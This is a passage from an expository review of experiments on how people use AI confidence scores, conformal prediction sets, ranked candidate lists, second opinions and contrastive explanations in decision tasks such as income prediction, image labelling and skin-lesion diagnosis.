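Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use such scores sensibly. They asked 72 crowd workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and showed for each how many people in ten with the same attribute earned that much. Participants practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more. Each time, they gave their own answer, received some information from an AI (a trained classifier), and chose either their own answer or the AI's as final. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

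The researchers varied three things across eight groups of nine people. Half of the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI is right on similar people. Half saw the AI's answer, while the others had to decide whether to delegate the case without seeing it. Half worked with an AI that lacked the most important attribute, marital status, and these participants knew they had information the AI didn't.

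The scores were well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of profiles from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so participants saw more low-confidence cases than they would have in a random sample. This lowered the AI's accuracy from 84% to 75%. Participants' own first answers were right 65% of the time.

People who saw no confidence score chose the AI's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. People who saw a score chose the AI's answer significantly more often than those who did not when its confidence was above 80%, and about as often when it was lower. The same pattern appeared among people who delegated to the AI without seeing its answer. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration, meaning that people trust the AI more when it is more reliable.

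This did not make the final answers significantly more accurate. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so they had few answers to change. When it was unsure, their own answers were still less accurate than the AI's, as they were at every confidence level. Having information about marital status that the AI lacked didn't significantly change how often people relied on it.

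The second experiment replaced the score with a local explanation, a bar chart of how much each attribute had pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers compared nine new participants who used the chart with two matching groups of nine from the first experiment, one in the AI-only condition and one with scores. People with the chart switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence, as did people in the AI-only condition. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three groups, and if anything it was lower with the chart.

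A reader could work out the AI's confidence from the chart, because the bars for and against its prediction nearly cancel out when the AI is unsure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants instead checked whether the longest bar made sense. Marital status was often the longest bar, and it looked like a sensible reason whether or not the AI was sure.

The second experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from explanations. It had nine people per group, so a simple comparison of two groups is significant only if they differ by at least about one standard deviation. The finding that people follow scores has better support because it comes from comparing 36 people with scores to 36 without.

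### When to defer to an unsure AI

Suppose an AI marks 20 cases as 60% confident and is right in 12 of them. A person who would be right in 10 should defer to the AI. If she takes the low score as a warning and relies on her own judgment, she gets two fewer cases right. A person who would be right in 16 should override the AI, and gets four more right by doing so. Both people see the same 60% score, which shows where the AI is weak but not whether they would do better on those cases.

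It also matters whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose they judge the same 20 cases, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 12 and the person in 10. If the person is right only where the AI is too, they disagree on just two cases, the AI is right in both, and nobody could get more than 12 right by choosing between their answers. If they are both right in only two cases, they disagree on the other 18, and someone who always knew which of them to believe would get all 20 right.

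Zhang and colleagues think their participants were close to the first situation, because the AI was trained on the same data that the participants' statistics came from. They expect scores to improve decisions more when the person and the AI have different information. A doctor who has examined the patient may be an example, but an experiment would have to confirm that her extra knowledge helps on the images that are hard for the system.

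### Why calibrated scores can be insufficient

A calibrated score can be hard to use even for someone who reasons perfectly. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that in some situations the best policy would require the user to trust a lower score more than a higher one. In this invented example, the score is the AI's probability that a tumour is dangerous, and the doctor forms her own impression before she sees it:

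| | AI's score is 40% | AI's score is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is not suspicious | 20 of 50 dangerous (40%) | 15 of 50 dangerous (30%) |
| Doctor is suspicious | 20 of 50 dangerous (40%) | 45 of 50 dangerous (90%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 dangerous | 60 of 100 dangerous |

The bottom row shows that the AI is perfectly calibrated. But when the doctor isn't suspicious, a tumour with the higher score is less likely to be dangerous. This could happen if a ruler in the photograph causes some of the higher scores, since the ruler wouldn't make her suspicious. If she should operate whenever the risk is above 35%, then among the patients whose tumours don't make her suspicious, she should operate on those with a score of 40% but not on those with a score of 60%. Hardly anyone would discover that rule from experience.

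The proposed solution is to align the AI's scores with the user's own confidence. In the example, this means the risk should never fall when either the score or the doctor's suspicion rises and the other stays the same. A user can then do as well as possible by relying on the AI more as its score rises, which is how people tend to use scores anyway. In data from four real decision tasks, people made better decisions on the tasks where the scores were aligned, but this is weak evidence because four tasks can differ in many other ways.

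*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a larger test, an online card game in which 703 people had help from an AI whose alignment the researchers could adjust. Closer alignment went with better results. Results also improved when the researchers recalibrated the scores to account for participants' confidence in their own predictions. In the tumour example, this would turn the 60% into 30% when the doctor isn't suspicious and 90% when she is. The system would have to ask for her opinion before showing her the score.

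A theoretical follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), shows that perfect alignment can also make it more efficient to learn the best decision policy for yes-or-no predictions.

### How sure people are of themselves

A doctor who compares the AI's confidence with her own can go wrong because she misjudges her own accuracy. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, studied this problem in three online experiments, again with income predictions.

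In the first study, 94 people gave an answer and their confidence in it for each of 20 profiles, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The AI was right on 9 of the 10 profiles where its confidence averaged 90% and on 6 of the 10 where it averaged 60%. The 50 people who saw the AI's confidence scores were not significantly more accurate than the 44 in the AI-only condition. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones.

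People whose own confidence was badly calibrated made more errors of both overreliance (correlation 0.34) and underreliance (0.40). Part of this link may be arithmetical, because someone who is often wrong while feeling sure has a large calibration error and also starts with more wrong answers to correct.

The second experiment tested three ways of calibrating people's self-confidence, with 241 participants and no AI help. One group had to think of reasons why their answer might be wrong, another could bet coins on each answer, and a third first practised on 20 profiles with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. All three groups were more accurate than a control group, but only those who thought of reasons or practised had significantly better calibrated confidence. As with explanations, self-ratings were misleading, because people in the control group, whose calibration was worst, rated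 their own confidence as more appropriate than people in those two groups did.

In the third experiment, 57 people received the feedback training and 60 did not, and all of them then saw the AI's answers with confidence scores. Trained participants gave more accurate final answers and rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers, but they accepted its wrong answers about as often as untrained participants did. When they disagreed with the AI, trained participants more often chose the answer held with more confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's.

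The training may have helped mainly by teaching people the task. Trained participants were right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's answers, compared with 75% for the AI, and they did not improve significantly after seeing them. The two groups were about equally accurate on the cases where they initially disagreed with the AI. A control group that practised on the same 20 profiles without feedback on confidence would have shown how much of the gain came from calibration.

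Following the more confident party can also lead to errors. Trained participants made significantly more errors than untrained ones when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Good calibration doesn't prevent such cases. Across the first experiment's 20 profiles, the well-calibrated AI gave one wrong answer with high confidence and six right answers with low confidence.

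### When the scores point the wrong way

The scores in these income experiments deserved some trust, unlike those in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025). Testing untrustworthy scores was not the purpose of that experiment, in which 288 people were asked to accept or reject eight loan applications after eight practice ones. One group had no AI help. The other five saw a trained classifier's recommendation, a confidence score and the classifier's accuracy on test data, 83%. Four of these five groups also got an explanation in the form of similar cases, feature contributions, a rule or counterfactuals.

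The researchers chose applications so that the AI was right on only five of the eight. The table shows how often people accepted its recommendations, averaged over the applications of each kind:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High score (68% to 85%) | 88% (2 applications) | 79% (2 applications) |
| Low score (9% to 43%) | 57% (3 applications) | 72% (1 application) |

People relied significantly more on recommendations with high confidence scores and found those decisions easier. But the AI was right on two of the four applications with high scores and three of the four with low ones. Someone who accepted every high-score recommendation and rejected every low-score one would have made three of the eight decisions correctly, compared with five for someone who accepted every recommendation.

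The scores were also hard to interpret. Cau and Spano calculated them from the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, and rescaled them to between 0 and 100. A score of 9% on this scale is not a probability of being right, which would be at least 50% on a yes-or-no question. They acknowledge the lack of calibration as a limitation.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Nobody saw a recommendation without one, and each application's score was the same for every participant, so the high scores and high acceptance may both have come from applications that looked clear-cut. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the stated 83% accuracy, which everyone with AI help saw. According to Cau and Spano, a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin found that the two interact. People may treat the accuracy figure as a fact and the score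 as only an estimate.

Adding explanations didn't significantly change the influence of the score. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals increased accuracy, but the result missed their significance threshold in the planned test, and direct comparisons between the displays found no differences. Participants ranked the AI's recommendation, score and accuracy above the explanation as a basis for their decision when the score was high, but about equal to it when the score was low. A high score may therefore distract people from an explanation that could reveal a mistake.

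Users can't easily protect themselves against miscalibrated confidence scores. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that such scores made people rely on the AI less appropriately and make worse decisions, and that people had difficulty noticing the miscalibration. In a second experiment, telling people how well the scores were calibrated helped them notice, but it also lowered their trust in the badly calibrated AI so much that they rejected many correct answers, and their decisions did not improve.

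#### Uncertainty across a whole system

A display can also show how often a system is unsure in general. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 German-speaking people to imagine choosing software that reads handwritten digits for a company. Ninety-six saw only accuracy percentages for two classifiers. The other 100 also saw a map for each classifier, with one dot per image coloured to show whether the classifier was certain or uncertain (a global explanation), and a few of the images with their labels (local explanations).

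People who saw the maps put more trust in the classifier with fewer uncertain dots. Newen and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps support trust calibration, but a classifier can also have few uncertain dots because it is overconfident. When asked what they had relied on, 36 people said the number of dots and 29 said whether the labels on individual images made sense. Checking the labels is safer, because anyone can see the fault when a classifier marks a neatly written 7 as uncertain and a scrawl as certain.

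The maps did not significantly change scores on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale or ratings of trust in the explanation, compared with the percentages alone. Participants only rated the classifiers and explanations and never had to accept or reject an answer.

### Confidence in a language model's text

Language models often give an answer without a confidence score, so readers judge from the text how likely the answer is to be right. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compares these judgments with the models' internal confidence and calls the difference the calibration gap. For example, if a model's internal confidence in an answer is 60% and readers of its explanation think the answer has an 80% chance of being right, the gap is 20 percentage points. A second measure, the discrimination gap, compares how well the model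 and its readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

When models explained their answers in their usual style, people overestimated how accurate the answers were, on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A doctor who reads three paragraphs in favour of type 3 may therefore feel surer than one who reads a single sentence, although the diagnosis is no more likely to be right. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

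This evidence concerns what people believe about an answer, and the income experiments show that people can have better-informed trust without making better decisions. An earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, also measured decisions. In it, 404 people answered medical questions with or without responses from a fictional AI search engine. When the responses expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

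An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people overrelied on the model less, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Expressions of uncertainty can help people choose which answers to check only if the model uses them more often when it is wrong. A model that hedged every answer would help no more with this choice than system A in the first table.

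## Ranked alternatives and prediction sets

From a score of 60%, the doctor can tell that the system's prediction of type 3 is uncertain, but not which other types it rates as likely. A list of candidates includes those types, and one of them may be a diagnosis she hadn't thought of. Seeing several candidates also tells her that the prediction is uncertain. The list narrows her search too, which helps little with five tumour types but a great deal with hundreds of possible labels.

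Longer lists take longer to read, and a wrong candidate may look plausible once the user has seen it. If the list is ranked, she may start from its order and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The list may also omit the right answer, and if she chooses only from the list, she will then be wrong however well she reads the image.

### Fixed lists and conformal sets

A top-k list shows the k most probable answers, for example the top three. Its length is the same however certain the system is, so it conveys uncertainty only if it also shows probabilities. A conformal prediction set varies in length, and coverage is the rate at which such sets contain the right answer.

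Conformal prediction works with any trained classifier, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities lead to long sets. The common "split" version, as Hullman and colleagues describe it, has four steps:

1. Choose a target coverage, $1-\alpha$, and set aside $n$ calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Give each calibration case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. A high score means that the classifier rated the right answer as unlikely.
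3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. For a new case, calculate 1 minus the probability of each possible label, and include every label for which the result is no higher than the threshold.

With nine calibration cases and a target of 80%, the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives three tumour types probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains only the first. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, it contains all three. A top-two list would show two types in both cases.

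Nine cases are too few for a target of 95%. The threshold would be the score at position 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so every set would include every label.

#### What the coverage guarantee promises

The procedure guarantees that

$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In the example, the new case's score for its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions among the ten scores. In eight of those positions it doesn't exceed the threshold, so the right answer is in the set. If the hospital changes its camera or starts to see different patients, the new cases may no longer be exchangeable with the old ones, and the guarantee lapses.

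Coverage is also an average over all cases, so it can be lower for some kinds of case than for others. Suppose 80 of 100 images are sharp and 20 are blurred. Sets that contain the right type for 72 of the sharp images and 8 of the blurred ones have 80% coverage overall, but only 40% on blurred images. A doctor looking at a blurred image would be badly wrong to read "80%" as the chance that the set for that image contains the right type. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that make this mistake and call the sets "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data. Some methods can approximate this guarantee for groups that the developer specifies in advance, such as blurred images, but they need more calibration data.

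The average also runs over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn, so the true coverage of any one threshold varies around the target. The standard deviation is about 12 percentage points with nine calibration cases and about 1 point with 1,000.

### Conformal sets compared with lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered trial with 450 people recruited online, 50 in each of nine groups. Each person did one of three tasks:

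- name an object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds (20 possible answers)
- name the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 possible answers)
- say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a company or a sports team (20 possible answers)

For each task, one group worked alone, one saw a trained model's three most probable answers, and one saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers measured how often the lists of three contained the right answer and used that rate as the target for the conformal sets. Participants knew this rate, but not which answer the model gave the highest probability.

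| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer is right | 83% | 67% | 91% |
| List of three contains the right answer | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| Conformal set contains the right answer | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Average number of answers in the conformal set | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Gain in people's accuracy, set over list (standard deviations) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| p-value of the gain | .01 | .02 | < .001 |

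People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three on every task. On emotions, for example, they scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. People with conformal sets were also more accurate than people without help on every task, whereas lists of three improved accuracy significantly only on emotions and names. People with conformal sets finished significantly faster than both other groups on names. The differences in time were not significant on the other two tasks, and people without help were the fastest on average on emotions.

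The p-values for accuracy come from one-sided tests, but all three gains would also be significant in two-sided ones. Cresswell and colleagues departed from their plan by changing the statistical test and replacing one dataset, which turned out to contain many non-English sentences. Neither change looks like a reason to doubt the results.

Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer, and a set of one is just an ordinary recommendation. Much of the gain over lists of three may therefore come from not adding two wrong answers to a right one. A further experiment with 50 people is consistent with this. It used slightly longer conformal sets for emotions, averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of the same length, but fewer sets had only one answer.

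The trial had no condition in which people saw only the model's top answer. On emotions and names, that answer was right more often than people with conformal sets were, so people who were shown it and copied it would have scored higher. The trial is good evidence that a list should get shorter when the model's confidence is high, but it can't show that offering alternatives is better than giving a single recommendation.

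### Conformal sets compared with ranked probabilities

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared a single AI recommendation with two kinds of label list. They asked 600 people online to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no AI help. The others saw a trained classifier's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. The sets listed the most probable labels first but gave no probabilities. Everyone could search for labels that weren't displayed. Twelve of the 16 photographs were heavily distorted, for example with blur or artificial snow, to make them unlike the images the classifier was trained on.

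Overall accuracy was 41% for people working alone, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets. The order of the three displays reversed on distorted images that were still easy for the classifier, where people scored 90% with the top answer, 86% with the top ten and 80% with conformal sets. All three displays always included the right label for these images, so the ten-point gap between sets and the top answer came from people missing or rejecting that label more often with sets.

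On distorted images that were hard for the classifier, conformal sets did better than the other two displays:

| | Alone | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shorter sets (30 labels on average)** | | | | |
| Display contains the right label | – | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| People's accuracy | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| **Longer sets (91 labels on average)** | | | | |
| Display contains the right label | – | 10% | 20% | 90% |
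| People's accuracy | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

In the last row, the top ten omitted the right label for four out of five images, and people who saw it scored 22 points lower than people with no help, even though they were free to search for other labels. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people relied too much on the list. Conformal sets avoided this loss, but people who had to look through 91 labels did no better than people with no help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to show no predictions in such cases.

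Unlike Cresswell and colleagues, they did not give the lists and sets equal coverage. On the hard images, conformal sets contained the right label far more often than the top ten did, largely because the sets were much longer. The distortions break exchangeability, so the sets had no coverage guarantee, and their 90% coverage was partly luck. In other selections of distorted images, coverage was nearer 80%. The experiment also used only ten photographs for each kind of image.

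As in the experiments on satisfaction, people's opinions poorly reflected these differences. When asked how much of their possible earnings they would give up to have the same display again, participants offered $1.70 for the top answer, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for conformal sets. Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Babbar and colleagues (2022), in which people trusted conformal sets more than single answers and found them more useful. That experiment had only 15 people per group, too few to tell whether the sets made people more accurate.

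Another option is to stop people from choosing anything outside the set. In a 2023 experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez with 16 possible labels, people were more accurate under this restriction than when they could choose freely. But they can't answer correctly when the set omits the right label, so the approach depends heavily on the set including that label as often as intended.

### What to do with a set

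Even a perfectly rational doctor may not know how to choose from a conformal set. Hullman and colleagues point out that a set doesn't indicate which of its members are more credible. With the threshold from the worked example, probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04 produce a set of two types, and so do 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05. The doctor would see the same set for both patients but should probably treat them differently.

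Suppose that before she sees the set, she thinks the tumour has a 1 in 2 chance of being type 1, a 1 in 3 chance of type 2 and a 1 in 6 chance of type 3. The set contains types 2 and 3, and its stated coverage is 95%. If she divides the 95% between the two listed types in proportion to her earlier estimates, she gets 63% for type 2, 32% for type 3 and 5% for type 1. If she rules out type 1 and treats the listed types as equally likely, she gets 50% for each. She can also ignore probabilities and choose the treatment with the least bad outcome if the tumour is the worse of the two listed types.

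These strategies can lead to different treatments, and Hullman and colleagues find no single best one for a doctor who wants the best result on average. Dividing up the 95% assumes that this particular set has a 95% chance of containing the right type, which coverage doesn't guarantee. The doctor would do better if she knew how often each type had been correct when this exact set appeared, but few users will have such records. Calibrated probabilities are easier to use, at least for a doctor with no relevant information beyond the system's, because she can weigh the probability of each type against the harm of getting it wrong.

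The cautious strategy has the best theoretical support. According to Hullman and colleagues, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) proved that it is optimal for someone who has only the prediction set and wants to limit the worst losses. Some clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues (2022) described a similar approach, saying they would use a set to rule out conditions that make a treatment dangerous.

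This is consistent with the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, because people can benefit from a prediction set without using it optimally. Hullman and colleagues accept that people don't necessarily use probabilities ideally either. But every mistake in the trial counted equally, which is rarely true in medicine. The set length that works well for naming emotions may be wrong for a clinic, and Hullman and colleagues warn against using any one experiment to choose a coverage level for people in general.

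### Probabilities for every diagnosis

Doctors took part in the best-known study of these displays. Tschandl and Rinner (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, report an online experiment with 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Participants assigned images of pigmented skin lesions to one of seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of four displays. Three of these came from the same trained classifier:

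| Display | Effect on accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |

The fourth display, which showed how often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis, also improved accuracy. Everyone gave a second answer with every display, so a second look alone can't explain the 13-point gain.

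The malignancy score was unlikely to help, because three of the seven diagnoses were malignant and a score of 84% doesn't indicate which of them is right. Tschandl and Rinner think it may be useful for deciding whether to do a biopsy. The similar images required more work, because participants saw the four closest matches for each diagnosis and had to infer the answer themselves. Over time, they enlarged fewer of the images. In the smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues, where similar cases seemed to help, people also saw the AI's prediction.

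The successful display combined alternatives with confidence, and was also the only one of the three to name the classifier's preferred diagnosis. No group saw that diagnosis alone, so we can't tell from the experiment what the other six probabilities added. Participants who changed their minds almost always switched to the top diagnosis, as they might have with a single recommendation. The lower ranks seem to have mattered mainly to participants who disagreed with the classifier. They typically kept their own diagnosis only if it was ranked second or third. Seeing her answer among the alternatives can reassure a doctor that it is reasonable, whether or not it is right.

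When shown the seven probabilities, individual participants did about as well as the classifier alone. The classifier's accuracy averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses, which appeared in equal numbers in each batch. Tschandl and Rinner claim that good AI support beats both doctors and AI, but they base this on the pooled answers of many raters who had seen the probabilities. The pooled answers were right 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the classifier on the same images.

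A follow-up with 155 participants tested what happens when the classifier is wrong. For some images, the researchers rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The median participant gained 9.5 points with the unaltered probabilities and lost 6.3 points with the altered ones. Participants at every level of experience were affected, including experts. Showing the other diagnoses did not protect them, but determining whether it reduced the harm would require a comparison with a single wrong recommendation.

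### When a shortlist beats either party alone

In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) use a mathematical model to work out when a shortlist should help. An algorithm ranks all the possible answers and shows the top few, and a person must pick from these the one she ranks highest. The algorithm in effect decides if the list has only one answer, and the person does if it has all of them.

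Both rankings contain random errors. In the main version of the model, the probability of a ranking depends on how many pairs of answers it puts in the wrong order:

$$\Pr(\text{ranking}) \propto e^{-\phi \times (\text{number of pairs in the wrong order})}$$

A higher $\phi$ means a more accurate ranking. The formula gives these results for three possible answers and a shortlist of two, with $\phi$ at 1 or 1.3:

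| | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Person with shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| Person more accurate, independent errors | 74.2% | 66.5% | 74.3% |
| Algorithm more accurate, independent errors | 66.5% | 74.2% | 71.4% |
| Equally accurate, person fully anchored | 66.5% | 66.5% | 55.2% |

In the first row, the shortlist omits the right answer 9% of the time, but more often it removes a wrong answer that the person would have chosen. Donahue and colleagues prove that when the person and the AI are equally accurate and make independent errors, a person choosing from the AI's shortlist of two is always more accurate than either alone, however many possible answers there are.

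The second and third rows show that it matters whether the person or the algorithm is more accurate. Once the algorithm puts the right answer on nearly every shortlist, improving it further achieves little, because the person still has to pick that answer. A person who is much less accurate than the algorithm will often discard its correct first choice. The trial by Cresswell and colleagues fits this pattern only roughly, because participants could also choose answers outside the set. On objects, people were more accurate than the model without help, and conformal sets improved their accuracy further. On emotions and names, the model's top answer was more accurate than people with sets.

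The last row describes a person who treats the algorithm's ranking as correct but makes random errors in following it. Donahue and colleagues prove that this person always does worse than the algorithm alone, however long the shortlist is. The result depends on her adding errors but no knowledge. This is an unusual kind of anchoring, because someone who fully trusted the list could take its first answer and match the algorithm.

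Partial anchoring is more realistic. In simulations with five possible answers, a person with a shortlist still did better than either the person or the AI alone when the anchoring was weak or the list was short. Simulations with a different model of errors gave similar results. Mistakes that the person and the AI share can also shrink or remove the benefit, even if the person forms an opinion before seeing the list. Shared mistakes limit the value of confidence scores too.

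## Second opinions and reasons for a different answer

A ranked list shows the doctor that type 2 is also possible, but gives her no reason to prefer it to type 3. An ordinary rationale gives her reasons for type 3 and leaves her to find the case against it herself. Researchers have tried several ways of supplying that case:

| Design | What the doctor might see |
|---|---|
| Second opinion | The AI recommends type 3, but a colleague chose type 2. |
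| Dissenting explanation | The AI recommends type 3 because the edge is ragged. Another model predicts type 2 because the colour is even. |
| Contrastive explanation | Many doctors would choose type 2 because the colour is even, but the ragged edge makes type 3 more likely. |
| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against each type, with no recommendation |

Any of these might stop her from accepting a wrong answer too quickly, but an argument against the AI's answer can also lead her to reject a correct one.

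### Second opinions without reasons

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three preregistered online experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. A trained classifier recommended an answer for each of 20 reviews and was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 people, one group was an AI-only condition. The other three also saw another crowd worker's answer to each review, without reasons. These "peers" had judged the reviews earlier without AI help, and Lu and colleagues grouped them by how often they had agreed with the classifier. The last two columns of this table follow from the agreement rates in the paper:

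| Peers | Agreed with the AI | Peers' own accuracy | How often the AI was right when a peer contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 77% | 72% | 57% |
| Medium agreement | 50% | 52% | 73% |
| Low agreement | 30% | 42% | 74% |

Second opinions significantly reduced overreliance and increased underreliance in all three groups. Accuracy did not change significantly. With high-agreement peers, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about 6. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so over 20 reviews the average person gained 0.6 right answers where the AI was wrong but lost 0.9 where it was right.

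In an exploratory analysis, a contradiction from a high-agreement peer cut people's odds of following the AI by about 70%, whether the AI was right or wrong. Such a contradiction was a useful warning because it lowered the chance that the AI was right from 75% to 57%, but the AI was still more likely to be right than the peer. Contradictions from the other peers were almost useless as warnings.

Most participants can't have read the reviews properly. Each review had at least 280 words, and the median participant finished the experiment in 176 seconds, or less than 9 seconds per review. Participants may have relied on the AI and the peer instead of reading. A doctor who has studied the image might weigh a colleague's opinion more carefully. The statistical tests also treated each person's 20 answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

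The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinions mattered. Lu and colleagues showed everyone outside the AI-only condition the same kind of peer answers, but told half of them that the answers came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference. Overreliance fell in most of the four groups with second opinions, but underreliance rose in all four, and two were significantly less accurate than the AI-only condition.

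#### Second opinions on request

The third experiment had 336 participants. Those outside the AI-only condition had to click a button to see a peer's answer, and only about a third of them ever did. Taken together, the groups with the button had significantly higher underreliance than the AI-only condition, but not significantly lower overreliance.

Results looked better for the 31 people who had requested at least one opinion from high-agreement peers. Lu and colleagues compared them with people with similar backgrounds in the AI-only condition. Overreliance was 47% among those who had asked and 61% among their matches, and underreliance was not significantly higher among those who had asked. Their accuracy was 73%, against 69% for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. People who asked low-agreement peers again rejected more of the AI's right answers as well as more of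 its wrong ones.

Asking may help because people can choose the cases they doubt, but they were only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong. In the high-agreement group, those who used the button clicked it on 51% of reviews where the AI was wrong and 47% where it was right. They may also have been more careful than the people they were matched with, since matching on age and education doesn't control for carefulness.

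### A second model with the opposite answer

A second opinion without reasons gives people no reasoning to examine. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) added reasons by training a second model and highlighting the words behind its prediction. Their 178 online participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The main classifier was 87% accurate on its test data and the second model 79%, but the researchers picked reviews on which the two disagreed, with the main classifier right on 12 and the second model on the other 8.

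One group saw only the main classifier's predictions, and another also saw the words supporting them. A third saw these words plus the second model's opposite prediction with its own highlighted words. The fourth saw the main classifier's prediction with the words for and against it, but no second prediction.

People who saw the dissenting explanation overrelied significantly less than people who saw only supporting words (p < .001), and their accuracy was not significantly different. They also overrelied less than people who saw words for and against from a single model (p = .009), so the effect didn't come merely from having more to read. The opposite prediction itself may have caused it, rather than the highlighted words, since nobody saw that prediction without highlighting.

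Reingold and colleagues don't report underreliance separately. They argue that accuracy would have dropped if the only effect had been that people rejected more correct predictions. But with 12 correct predictions and 8 wrong ones, a 15-point fall in overreliance exactly offsets a 10-point rise in underreliance in its effect on accuracy.

A later comparison suggests that something like this happened. Another 45 people judged the same reviews without any AI and were right 61% of the time. People with dissenting explanations agreed with the main classifier about as often as these unaided people, who had never seen its predictions. The dissent seems to have cancelled the classifier's influence, both when the classifier was right and when it was wrong. That did no harm here, because the classifier was right on only 60% of the chosen reviews. On ordinary reviews it was right 87% of the time, so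 people would have lost useful advice.

### Contrastive explanations

Unlike second opinions and dissenting explanations, which challenge the AI's answer, a contrastive explanation supports it by comparing it with the answer the user probably has in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether such explanations help people learn. Their 628 online participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals, fitness levels and preferences.

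One of these people, Natalie, is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. She likes group activities and being indoors. The system produces its explanation in four steps:

1. A model of the task recommends an exercise, here pilates. Its weights come from the choices of an expert in kinesiology, the study of body movement.
2. A second model, trained on the choices of lay people, predicts the most likely answer other than the AI's, here resistance training.
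3. The system compares the two exercises on each criterion, such as intensity, muscle building or flexibility.
4. GPT-4 turns the differences into a short text, which concedes that resistance training may build more muscle but says that pilates does more for flexibility.

For the third step, the system calculates a difference for each criterion $c$:

$$\text{difference}_c = w_c \times (\text{fit of the AI's exercise}_c - \text{fit of the likely human choice}_c)$$

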